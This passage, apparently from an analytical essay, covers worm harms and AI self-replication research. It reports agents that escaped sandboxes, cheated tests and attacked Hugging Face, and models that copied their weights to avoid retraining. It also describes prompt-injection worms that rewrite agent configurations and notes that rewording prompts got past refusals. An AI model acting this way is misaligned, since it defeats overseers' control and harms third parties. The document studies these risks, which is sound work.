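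Halstead and Righetti estimate the total damage at about $10 billion, and think worse versions of either worm could plausibly have caused around $100 billion. These figures are rough, because companies rarely publish their losses in full and lost sales are hard to separate from delayed ones.

NotPetya's makers may not have cared whether it left Ukraine, or may have been content to punish foreign companies for doing business there. When they chose M.E.Doc as the way in, they could have found out that such companies used it. The damage to Rosneft suggests that they did not fully control the result, but it does not show that they wanted to spare everyone else.

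### A wrong parameter, a failed boundary and reuse by others

Morris's one-in-seven ratio is the clearest case of a wrong parameter. The rule did what he wrote it to do, but he had misjudged how often copies would meet. A small trial might not have revealed this, because an established copy meets few new ones on a network of five computers but meets them constantly when thousands of machines are infected. The faulty check that Eichin and Rochlis describe was an ordinary bug, and a trial with many copies arriving at once would have had a better chance of exposing it.

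NotPetya spread beyond Ukraine because its makers restricted it only at the point of entry. They chose a Ukrainian program to get in, but once inside a company's network, the worm wiped computers without checking whether they were in Ukraine. Stuxnet's payload checked its surroundings before it acted, so Stuxnet could reach about 100,000 computers with little known damage outside its target, while NotPetya did billions of dollars' worth. As with introduced species, the extent of the spread was a poor guide to the harm.

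A payload check like Stuxnet's depends on the target being unusual. Natanz had rare equipment running at rare speeds, whereas an office computer in Kyiv is much like one in Copenhagen. NotPetya's makers could have added a check on language or time-zone settings, but the worm would then have missed some Ukrainian computers and still hit some foreign ones.

Reuse by others is different because no program runs out of control. EternalBlue did not spread until other people built worms around it. The NSA could have tested the exploit perfectly and still lost control of it when the Shadow Brokers published the code. Stuxnet was also reused, on a smaller scale, when criminals put one of its USB methods into unrelated malicious programs within weeks of its discovery.

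In 1988, after reconstructing the Morris worm's source code, the MIT team decided not to publish it because they feared someone would add a destructive line or two and release it again. They did publish a detailed account of how the worm worked, reasoning that writing a new one from the description would take far more skill. Hoy and colleagues report that experts thought a slightly enhanced version could have erased files or gone unnoticed for weeks while it changed them.

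WannaCry combines reuse with a mistake that helped its victims. If its makers had left out the web address or registered it themselves, the worm would have kept spreading for much longer. The same kind of carelessness can therefore make one worm fall short of its makers' intentions and another exceed them. But these errors are unlikely to cancel out over many worms, because those that fall short often go unnoticed, while a single worm that goes too far can cost billions.

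### Whether these harms are agentless

People with aims wrote all four worms, but the worms themselves had no aims, so the harm they did can still be agentless in the sense defined earlier. No copy of NotPetya decided to attack Maersk, and Morris could not stop his worm once he regretted releasing it. After a worm's release, the harm depended on its code and the computers it reached.

The opposite answer is that a worm is a tool, and the person who uses it is responsible for the harm it does. A landmine has no mind and may kill a farmer decades after the soldier who laid it has died, but nobody calls it agentless. By this reasoning, people deliberately broke the centrifuges at Natanz, and the worm was their tool. Even Morris's worm could spread because he knew about flaws in other people's software.

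It seems better to ask whether the makers intended each harm than whether they intended everything a worm did. One test is whether they would have changed the code if they had seen the result in advance. Morris almost certainly would have, since he tried to help people stop his worm on the night he released it. Stuxnet's makers would have left the attack on the centrifuges as it was, though they might have restricted the spread to avoid discovery. WannaCry's makers would at least have fixed the payment system, but might not have minded the cancelled hospital appointments. NotPetya's damage outside Ukraine is hard to classify without knowing whether its makers considered it.

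By this test, the overloaded computers of 1988 are the best example of agentless harm among the four cases, and also the mildest. The worms that did the most damage came from people who wanted to do harm and at most misjudged how much they would do or to whom. Agentless spread made that harm far larger, but those people included the destructive code on purpose. Overload alone can stop essential services, so a worm that nobody meant to be destructive could still do severe damage, but none of these four cases is an example.

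## AI systems that copy themselves

In November 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described a danger it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire computers, copy themselves onto them and evade attempts to shut them down. The following April, the UK government's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests each step of replication separately. The institute tested seven models and gave results for the best five. These models were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to set up copies on new machines and keep access to them, so they did not yet pose a credible threat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed on 15 of 20 kinds of task, but passing required only a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, which a model has if it succeeds on 7% of its tries.

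To replicate, an AI system has to copy its weights, obtain a machine that can run them, get the model working there, and set the copy to repeat the process. Without the last step, replication stops after one extra copy. An ordinary worm's difficulty is mostly in breaking in, because it is a small program that runs on any computer of the right type. But the weights of a mid-sized open model can take up more than 100 gigabytes, and the model runs well only on machines with GPUs, specialised processors that most computers lack or have only in small versions.

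Closed models such as Claude and GPT run on their companies' servers, so an agent based on one would have to steal the weights before it could copy itself. It could instead install a different model that anyone can download. That is replication only in a loose sense, because the new model may be too weak to repeat the process.

### From open machines to chains of break-ins

Early experiments did not require AI systems to break into the machines they copied themselves to. In March 2025 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of 32 AI systems could set up a working copy of themselves without human help, including some small enough to run on a personal computer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) notes that one of these models succeeded in 70% of attempts, but that the Fudan team had given it direct access to the target machine.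 In the main experiment a user told the system to replicate. The team also planted a file containing a notice that the system would soon be shut down for good, and in some cases the system then copied itself without being told to.

In an experiment by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, the agent also had to break into another machine before copying itself there. They put the agent on one machine and a web application with a planted weakness on the other. They prompted the agent to break in, obtain the login details and install a working model there. The agent had to find the weakness and work out how to use it. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered a request.

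| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
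| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models, open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT agents installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Leaving out refusals is reasonable for measuring ability, but refusals prevent spread. With refusals included, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 15% of runs and Qwen3.5-122B in 7%.

Breaking into the target was usually easier than making a working copy. Claude Opus 4 took full control of the target in every run but produced a working copy in only two. The success rate rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released nine months later. Both companies have since released stronger models, so these figures are out of date.

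Air and colleagues then used successful copies of Qwen3.5-122B to attack further machines. Excluding refusals, the success rate was 9% for the second machine and 6% for the third. If each copy tried only once, a chain would therefore get through all three machines about one time in a thousand, although a real copy could try again. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers gave it one prompt at the start and did not intervene again. Because this was a single chain, it doesn't establish how often such a spread would succeed.

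The aim to spread came from that prompt, which each copy passed on to the next along with the weights. A copy of the weights alone would have sat idle, as Boudry says of language models in general. The system that replicated therefore included the model, its tools and instructions. Like the Morris worm, it could continue without its makers, and it didn't need an initial wish to spread.

Unlike a virus or an ordinary worm, an AI model can refuse to copy itself. Qwen3.5-122B refused none of its 114 runs against the second machine but 327 of its 421 runs against the third. Air and colleagues doubt that refusals would be much of a defence, because rewording the prompt often got round them and anyone with the weights can train them away. If the wording varied slightly between copies, selection over a long chain would favour wordings that models rarely refuse. This didn't happen in the demonstration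 because the prompt stayed the same.

The targets were easy to attack. Each had one simple weakness, no defensive software, and login details stored where real applications rarely keep them. The prompt gave the target's address, and the target had suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are both powerful enough and vulnerable.

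In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts say that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine where people work with AI, and that some agents downloaded the weights from the public site Hugging Face without being told to. They also say that a copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically need ten days to detect a break-in. The objection is strong for an ordinary office network but weaker for servers that already run AI models. However, those servers are expensive, and their owners have good reason to notice when someone else uses them.

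### A worm that works out its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) described a worm that used an open-weight language model to choose its attacks. The model dated from 2025 and was small enough to run on one GPU. The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, including servers, office computers and small connected devices, and let it run for a week each time without intervening.

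On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (61.8%). The copies reached an average of about five generations and a maximum of seven. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but this is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 weaknesses.

The worm found the right weakness in 82% of attempts but gained full control in only 44%, mostly because the model wrote faulty code. When an attack failed, other copies tried the same machine again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, at least one of four would succeed about 90% of the time. Real attempts were not independent, because some machines were much harder to break into than others, but repetition still let a fairly weak model spread through most of the network. The number of infected machines rose at a roughly steady rate at first and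 then levelled off.

Unlike WannaCry, this worm did not depend on a single flaw that a patch could close. The researchers also tested it on three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training ended. The worm received public information about these flaws while running and gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It used what it observed about a machine to choose its next step, which is a limited kind of strategic adaptation.

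Sometimes a copy also rewrote parts of the worm's code to get past a security control, although the researchers had not told it to improve itself. If copies passed such changes on, the worm would have some of the heritable variation that selection needs. Unlike a virus's mutations, this variation would come from attempts to solve a problem.

The experiment's design helped the worm. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had active defences. The model was unreliable at installing copies, so Guan and colleagues wrote special tools for it, which let it succeed on 88% of the machines it had taken over. In the main runs, the worm copied only its control program, which queried a model running on a shared pool of GPUs. The researchers tested copying the model separately, and this worked in 22 of 32 attempts. The main runs are therefore good evidence that an AI worm can spread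 through a vulnerable network, but weaker evidence that it could supply its own computing power.

The researchers designed the worm to spread. Its program led the model through a fixed series of stages that ended with launching a copy. As with the Morris worm, people set the goal, but here the researchers let the model work out much of how to achieve it.

### Small models on household devices

Household devices are far more common than GPU servers and often have worse security. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, estimated in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that small models might be only months away from replicating on such devices.

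*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes a Google model with 26 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, running on 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each. The model was split across the boxes because none had enough memory for all of it. It produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so a page of 500 words would take nearly half an hour. People had set this system up, so the test was whether the hardware could run a model at all. In another test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to get a language model running on nine types of hardware without help, and it succeeded on eight.

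The spreading test used eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not combine them. A Chinese account, 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), adds that GLM-5.2 reached seven machines in the remaining trial, and that it installed a different model, with 8 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 therefore did not copy itself, and the small model it installed probably could not have kept spreading alone.

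Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system project, objected that Anthropic's own software had launched the programs and told them to spread, and that the target machines required no login. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote. He is right that this setup removed most of the work of breaking in and that the experimenters supplied the aim to spread. But Zhou and Freeman were open about the simplification. Saxton reports that they called the results an upper bound and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also noted that the tests left out some security steps.

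Leaving out the login matters less for cheap household devices than for a company's servers, because many household devices are poorly protected. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, contained more than two million at its peak, mostly television boxes and cheap routers, according to 量子位. In groups of 15, that many boxes could run about 133,000 slow copies of the Google model. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considers the threat less novel than it seems. Kimwolf supports this view, because ordinary malicious software already spreads through these devices without AI. A model would mainly add the ability to handle devices that its makers had not planned for.

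Most such devices can hold only a very small model by themselves. Saxton ran a model with a billion parameters on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices it could control. The model tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. A single evening's experiment is weak evidence, but it suggests that the smallest models are still unreliable.

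In Anthropic's tests, small models also left notes for later copies, a simple form of inheritance. Their success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Copies could learn directly from earlier copies' mistakes, so they could improve without selection.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A small model that passed the test would still have to break into real devices and keep running on them. Even then, Zhou and Freeman expect it to spread slowly, with a doubling time of days.

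### Agents that left their test environments

Researchers chose the targets in the experiments above, but in the July 2026 incident that Boudry's readers cited, OpenAI's agents chose some of their own targets, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. It ran the agents in separate sandboxes, environments cut off from the internet, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

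OpenAI's technical report traces the events to May, when agents began using an internal software store in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that on-call staff then decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage of the store. They later used a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet, and from there broke into Hugging Face. They also entered systems belonging to others, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs.

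Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had suffered an unusually automated attack. It had gone to the police before it knew where the attack came from (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI later let two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spend six days at the company investigating. METR published the results as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat on the test. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and 700 agents joined the attack. According to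 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the message board had already been wiped once and had reappeared.

OpenAI describes break-ins and unauthorised communication, not self-replication. Methods and messages spread between agents that OpenAI had started itself. But the agents also escaped their sandbox and reached other people's machines, and both abilities would help a system that did copy itself.

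The agents' goal came from the task they were given. OpenAI calls their actions an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity specialist Alan Woodward, who rejects the idea that the agent had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Woodward seems right about where the goal came from, but his description makes the agents sound more obedient than they were. OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, and it says their actions conflicted with the goals of their assigned tasks.

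Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported an escape in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document that describes the model's tests and risks. A tester had told an early version of the model to try to escape its sandbox and message the researcher in charge. It did both, and then, without being asked, published details of its method on several obscure public websites. Air and colleagues note that the incident did not involve copying weights.

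### Copying without an instruction to copy

In some experiments, models have tried to copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. In another 2024 study, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model was then given an opportunity to copy out its weights, it took the opportunity in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

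In both cases, the experimenters set up a threat to which copying was an obvious response, so the results are poor evidence that models generally aim to spread. They do show that a model's other aims and its beliefs about its situation can lead it to aim to copy itself.

Copying can also be useful for ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure, and more than half of the models tried to replicate. An agent that has to keep a busy service running may start extra copies for the same reason a human administrator would. If nobody limits the number of copies or shuts down the spare ones afterwards, they could multiply without the operator or the agent intending it.

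A more general argument is that any agent with a long task does better if it stays running and controls more resources, whatever the task is. Air and colleagues expect this to matter more as companies train models for longer work, but they accept that current systems may have no lasting motive to replicate. By their account, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) recorded a rise in success on self-replication tests from 5% to 60% in two years, but no spontaneous attempts. The lack of spontaneous attempts is reassuring about the situations AISI tested, but less so about long tasks with a tempting shortcut, since OpenAI's agents left their sandbox without being instructed to.

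## Models of worm spread and forecasts of AI replication

Zhou and Freeman expect that a small AI model spreading on household devices would take days to double its numbers, but no such spread has happened yet. Researchers have made similar forecasts about computer viruses and worms since about 1990, and real outbreaks have tested several of them. The equations behind these forecasts worked best for simple worms over a few hours. They did worse once defenders reacted, the network filled up or people changed how they used their computers.

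### A threshold for computer viruses

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM adapted epidemic theory to computer viruses in 1991. A computer virus in the narrow sense needs people to carry it between machines, at the time mostly on floppy disks. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) notes that Kephart and White used a directed random graph, in which each point was a computer and one-way links, placed at random, showed which computers could infect which others.

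White, Kephart and Chess (1995), in *Computer Viruses*, describe the model in terms of births and deaths. An infected computer infects others at a birth rate β, and people find and remove the virus at a death rate γ. Unlike a recovered person in the SIR model, a cleaned computer can catch the same virus again. If i is the share of computers with the virus, and computers mix at random, then:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − γi

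The virus can spread only if β is larger than γ, that is, if R0 is above 1. The infected fraction then levels off at i = 1 − γ/β, where new infections balance removals. If β is five times γ, 80% of computers are infected at that point.

IBM had monitored several hundred thousand PCs for six years, so the group could compare the theory with real incidents. By 1995 there were thousands of DOS viruses, but fewer than 10% of them had ever turned up in an incident, and ten viruses caused over two thirds of the incidents. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes the rarity of most viruses partly to their being below the threshold.

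The equation worked much less well for the viruses that did spread. They took months or years to become common, and even the most common reached only a small percentage of computers. White and colleagues attribute the slow growth to how people shared software. Someone who swaps disks with the same few coworkers soon has nobody new to infect, so the number of infected computers may rise in roughly a straight line instead of doubling.

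The Michelangelo virus was a public test of this view. It overwrote data on any infected PC started on 6 March. In early 1992, news reports predicted that it would wipe hundreds of thousands of computers, and later reports predicted millions. The IBM group's data suggested that it would destroy data on about as many machines as ordinary disk failures would that day. The predicted disaster did not happen, and the group later wrote that people who predict doom in this field have poor track records.

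But the theory takes the birth and death rates as given, and these can change for reasons unrelated to the virus. Brain, one of the first PC viruses, spread when people started their computers from floppy disks. It became rare after hard disks replaced floppies for that purpose, although its code had not changed. A forecast based on its birth rate in 1987 would have badly overestimated its later spread.

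### Code Red

Random mixing is a much better assumption for worms that search the internet for victims, because their spread does not depend on who swaps disks with whom. Code Red attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001. Its first version barely spread, because every copy worked through the same lists of supposedly random addresses. A corrected version appeared on 19 July, and *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) modelled its spread.

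Let a be the share of vulnerable servers that the worm has infected, and let K be the number of vulnerable servers that each copy finds per hour at the start. As the worm spreads, a growing share of the servers it finds already have it, which gives:

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

This is the IBM equation without a death rate. Its solution is an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, in which T is the time when the worm has infected half of the vulnerable servers:

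a = e^(K(t − T)) / (1 + e^(K(t − T)))

A value of K = 1.8 per hour matched the attacks recorded at one organisation quite well. At that rate the number of infected servers doubles every (ln 2)/K hours, or about 23 minutes, and rises from 1% to 99% of the total in about five hours. The worm had reached most of its targets by midnight Universal Time, when it was programmed to stop spreading.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a slower pace for Code Red, with a doubling time of 37 minutes, which would make K about 1.1. We can check this because each copy of a worm that tries random addresses should find new victims at a rate equal to its scanning speed times the share of addresses that are vulnerable. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* gives Code Red's speed as about six attempts a second, and Moore and colleagues say that it infected more than 359,000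 machines. With about 4.3 billion possible addresses, each copy would find 1.8 new victims per hour. This favours a doubling time of 23 minutes, unless the scanning speed was itself estimated from the growth curve.

Code Red started spreading again on 1 August, with a K of 0.7. The worm was the same, so Staniford and colleagues inferred that a little under 40% of the servers vulnerable in July were still vulnerable. People had apparently repaired the rest in less than two weeks. A forecast for August that used July's K would have predicted growth two and a half times too fast.

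The model leaves out such repairs, assuming that the number of vulnerable servers is fixed and that an infected server stays infected. CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, found that people had patched, restarted or blocked many of the infected machines even on the first day. The curve still fitted because the worm spread much faster than people repaired machines. But the model could not explain why Code Red later came back every month.

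### Slammer

Staniford and colleagues also warned that a better-designed worm could infect most of its targets in minutes. They thought the slowest part of an outbreak was reaching the first 10,000 machines, and that an attacker could avoid it by preparing a list of likely victims in advance. Slammer, which attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, spread that fast without such a list.

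Slammer spread quickly because the whole worm fitted into a single 404-byte packet, and it could send the next packet without waiting for a reply. CAIDA (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. The calculation used for Code Red gives a similar result. Each copy made about 4,000 attempts a second, and Moore and colleagues counted about 75,000 infected machines, which gives a doubling time of about ten seconds. They considered their count a minimum, and 88,000 machines would give 8.5 seconds.

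The logistic curve stopped fitting Slammer's spread long before the worm ran out of vulnerable machines. At 4,000 attempts a second each, 75,000 machines would have made 300 million attempts a second. The actual rate levelled off at just over 55 million after about three minutes, because the copies were competing for the same network connections. Slammer still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many network operators began to block it within an hour, which relieved the congestion but came too late to prevent most infections.

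Slammer had no destructive code, but it disrupted cash machines, airline flights and an emergency call centre's computers by flooding networks. This makes it a better example than the Morris worm of serious harm from copying alone. Nobody has identified its author, so we can't tell whether they intended the disruption.

### Networks with hubs

Random mixing could not easily explain the spread of email viruses. If most viruses are rare but last for years, nearly all of them would need birth rates just above the threshold, which would be a strange coincidence. In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed that the shape of the network explained this pattern. They analysed records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000 and found that strains typically lasted for 6 to 14 months, although antivirus software that could remove them usually appeared within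 weeks.

In a scale-free network, most points have few links and a small number of hubs have a huge number. A hub is easy to infect because it has so many neighbours, and it can then infect all of them. Let λ be the rate of infection along each link divided by the rate of removal. In a network where every computer has about six links, a virus needs a λ above roughly 1/6 to persist. In the scale-free network that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani studied, which also had six links per computer on average, there was no threshold. The share of infected computers was instead approximately:

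ρ = 2e^(−1/(3λ))

If λ is 0.1, a virus would die out in the even network but persist on about 7% of computers in the scale-free one. If λ is 0.05, it would persist on about 0.25% of them. The theory thus accounts for viruses that are both long-lived and rare.

*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2010) gives a more general result that helps explain why hubs have this effect. For a wide range of epidemic models, the threshold depends on a single property of the network, the largest eigenvalue of its table of connections, which measures how well the network as a whole passes things on. If every computer has six links, the eigenvalue is 6. In a network of one hub and 10,000 neighbours with no other links, it is 100, even though the computers average only about two links each. The threshold for λ is one divided by the eigenvalue, so it falls towards zero as the hubs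 get larger.

Hubs in real networks are limited in size, so the threshold can be very low but not zero. eWeek reported a different objection from the mathematician Alun Lloyd, who noted that the result comes from a model in which a cleaned computer can catch the same virus again and pass it on, whereas lasting immunity would change how long an infection persists. The theory also applies poorly to Code Red and Slammer, because any copy of those worms could contact any vulnerable machine directly. It may apply better to AI agents that exchange messages or files, because some accounts and documents have far more readers than others.

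### Agents that help one another to spread

These models assume that the number of machines already infected affects the chance of infecting the next one only by reducing the number of targets left. Unlike copies of Slammer, AI agents can share what they have learned about a difficult target. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model how such sharing could affect a population of agents that obtain computing power and use it to start more agents.

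They begin with agents that work separately. In each time interval of length τ, an agent's attempt to add agents succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ agents on average, while the population loses a fraction μ of its members because defenders shut them down or they run out of resources. The number of agents N then changes as follows:

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows only if q is larger than μ/κ. This is equivalent to the usual epidemic threshold, R0 > 1, because an agent lasts 1/μ intervals on average and adds κq agents in each, so R0 is κq/μ. Starting with more agents doesn't make the population grow if q is below the threshold.

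If the agents work together on one attempt, its chance of success depends on how many there are. Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. Searching one level deeper solves a fixed share of the cases that have failed so far, but it multiplies the work. Extra agents therefore help, though each doubling of their number helps only a little. If one agent alone succeeds with probability p₁, then N agents succeed with probability:

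p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁)N^(−b)

The exponent b measures how much they gain from working together. Replacing q with p(N) in the growth equation gives a critical population where κp(N) = μ. Smaller populations shrink and larger ones grow, which is the strong Allee effect that ecologists describe in animals.

Suppose that μ = 0.4, κ = 2, p₁ = 0.05 and b = 0.05, so that p(N) = 1 − 0.95N^(−0.05). The population grows if p(N) is above 0.4/2, or 20%. Setting 0.95N^(−0.05) equal to 0.8 gives N = (0.95/0.8)^20, which is about 31.

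| Number of agents | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Growth rate per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −30% |
| 20 | 18% | −4% |
| 31 | 20% | about 0 |
| 100 | 25% | +9% |
| 1,000 | 33% | +25% |

Each agent in the group of 1,000 is no more capable than the single agent. A laboratory that tested 20 of them would correctly find that they could not sustain themselves, but it would be wrong to conclude the same about 100.

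The critical population is extremely sensitive to b, for which there is very little evidence. OpenAI has published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to these results and got values of b from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the example above, those values put the critical population between about 12 and 970. Each fit uses only three points, and the test did not involve adding agents. OpenAI has used about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, far more than anyone has publicly tested in this way.

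The loss rate matters just as much. If defenders removed 80% of the agents in each interval instead of 40%, the critical population in the example would rise about 300-fold, from 31 to about 9,800. Because the critical population is so sensitive to losses, a modest drop in defenders' performance could greatly lower it.

Crawley and Tanaka also assume that one success lets every member of the group add agents, so that 1,000 agents gain a hundred times as many new members as ten do. This is plausible if they find a password that opens a large cloud account, but much less plausible if each break-in yields one server. If each success added a fixed number of agents, the gains could never exceed that number, while the losses would keep rising with the population. The group would then have a maximum size, however well its members cooperated.

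They also examine other ways cooperation could break down. In their main example, the critical population is about 463. If agents in large groups interfere with each other badly enough, the population grows only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents. They present the model as a way of thinking about the problem, not as a numerical prediction, which seems right. The model gives good reason to think that tests of small groups can be misleading, but no reason to think that any present population is near a threshold.

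### Reproduction numbers for self-copying prompts

A prompt can also replicate without anyone copying a model, by spreading between AI agents that are already running and serve as its hosts. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this with Morris II, named after the worm of 1988. They sent an AI email assistant an email containing instructions. The assistant stored the email and later repeated the instructions in its outgoing mail. Another assistant that received this mail could do the same.

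*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a more persistent worm on OpenClaw, a program that lets people run a personal AI agent connected to their messaging apps. A message gets an agent to write the worm's instructions into its own configuration file. The agent then reads them every time it starts and passes them on to other agents in its chats. In 2,250 trials on an isolated test system, the whole cycle worked 63% of the time, with success rates from 40% to 84% depending on the AI model.

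Zhang and colleagues turned these rates into a reproduction number by assuming that each infected agent meets five others per cycle. Multiplying 5 by 0.40 and 0.84 gives 2.0 and 4.2, which they label R0. But these are new infections per cycle, and R0 is the total number of infections that one case causes before it ends. Their projection assumes that people clean 5% of infected agents each cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. By the standard definition, R0 would then be between 40 and 84.

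They also give a ratio that does include recovery, which ranges from 21 to 32. It is lower because they first convert the figures per cycle into continuous rates. All of these numbers are far above 1, so the error doesn't affect their main conclusion that the worm would spread. The error matters more when contacts are rare. If each agent met only one other per cycle, their first method would give 0.63, which suggests the worm would die out. But with 5% of infections removed per cycle, its R0 would be about 13.

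With one contact per cycle and half of infections removed each time, the standard calculation gives an R0 of 1.26, but Zhang and colleagues' converted rates give about 0.7. The results differ depending on whether people can clean an agent in the same cycle it catches the worm. In this case, the worm dies out if they can and spreads if they can't. When R0 is close to 1, a detail that seems purely technical can reverse the forecast.

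The success rates come from experiments, but the five contacts per cycle and the 5% removal rate are assumptions. Real chats also contain many other messages, and people reading them might notice one agent asking another to change its configuration. The success rate also varies along a chain. When agents passed on the instructions in their own words, the wording became vaguer and chains lasted three steps on average, out of a maximum of five. Chains lasted more than four steps when agents passed on a link or an add-on containing the exact text.

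An agent's settings can determine whether a worm succeeds. When Zhang and colleagues ran the agents' tools in a sandbox, so that changes to the configuration file did not last, the worm failed every time. None of the 82 public configurations they could read had the sandbox turned on. Blocking shell commands stopped the worm from doing damage but not from spreading, so agents passed it on without showing symptoms.

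*AgentWorm* assumes a rate at which agents meet, and *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) suggests that this rate limits the spread. Its assistants read and write documents for their users and remember things between tasks, but never talk to one another. An instruction hidden in one document gets an assistant to remember it and to send every later document through the attacker's server, which adds a clean copy of the attack. The experimenters simulated three groups of 30 people, each with one assistant, and ran four AI models in each group.

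Assistants infected in the first 15 time steps each passed the infection to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, depending on the model. Those infected in the next 15 steps passed it to fewer than one on average, because few uninfected assistants remained. These averages are based on counts of actual transmissions, so they are closer to the standard meaning of a reproduction number than Zhang and colleagues' figures are. But a group of 30 quickly runs out of uninfected assistants, so the averages are probably lower than R0 would be in a large population.

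They are also imprecise, because each average is based on only 19 to 30 assistants. The highest, 2.1 for Kimi-K2.6, includes one assistant that infected 19 others. Without it, the average would be about 1.4. Overall, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, and the 20% that infected the most others caused 69% of the transmissions. The dispersion parameter k was 0.79 for all models together, so transmission was less uneven than in most estimates for COVID-19.

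The number of infected assistants rose by about one every two time steps rather than doubling at a steady pace. White and colleagues had found similar growth for viruses on floppy disks, for a similar reason. In smaller simulations by the same team that tested the assistants, uninfected assistants that read an infected document adopted the attacker's goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the documents that uninfected assistants read were infected. In one of the groups of 30, a single infected document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps, so cleaning an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak. However, the experimenters' schedule determined which assistants read which documents, and nobody knows how often real assistants read each other's documents.

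### How long twenty doublings take

Steady doubling is the worst case in most of these models, and it helps estimate how long people would have to respond. Twenty doublings turn one copy into just over a million. The table uses a doubling time of three days for AI on household devices, as an example of the "days" that Zhou and Freeman expect.

| Replicator | Doubling time | From one copy to a million | From a thousand copies to a million |
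|---|---|---|---|
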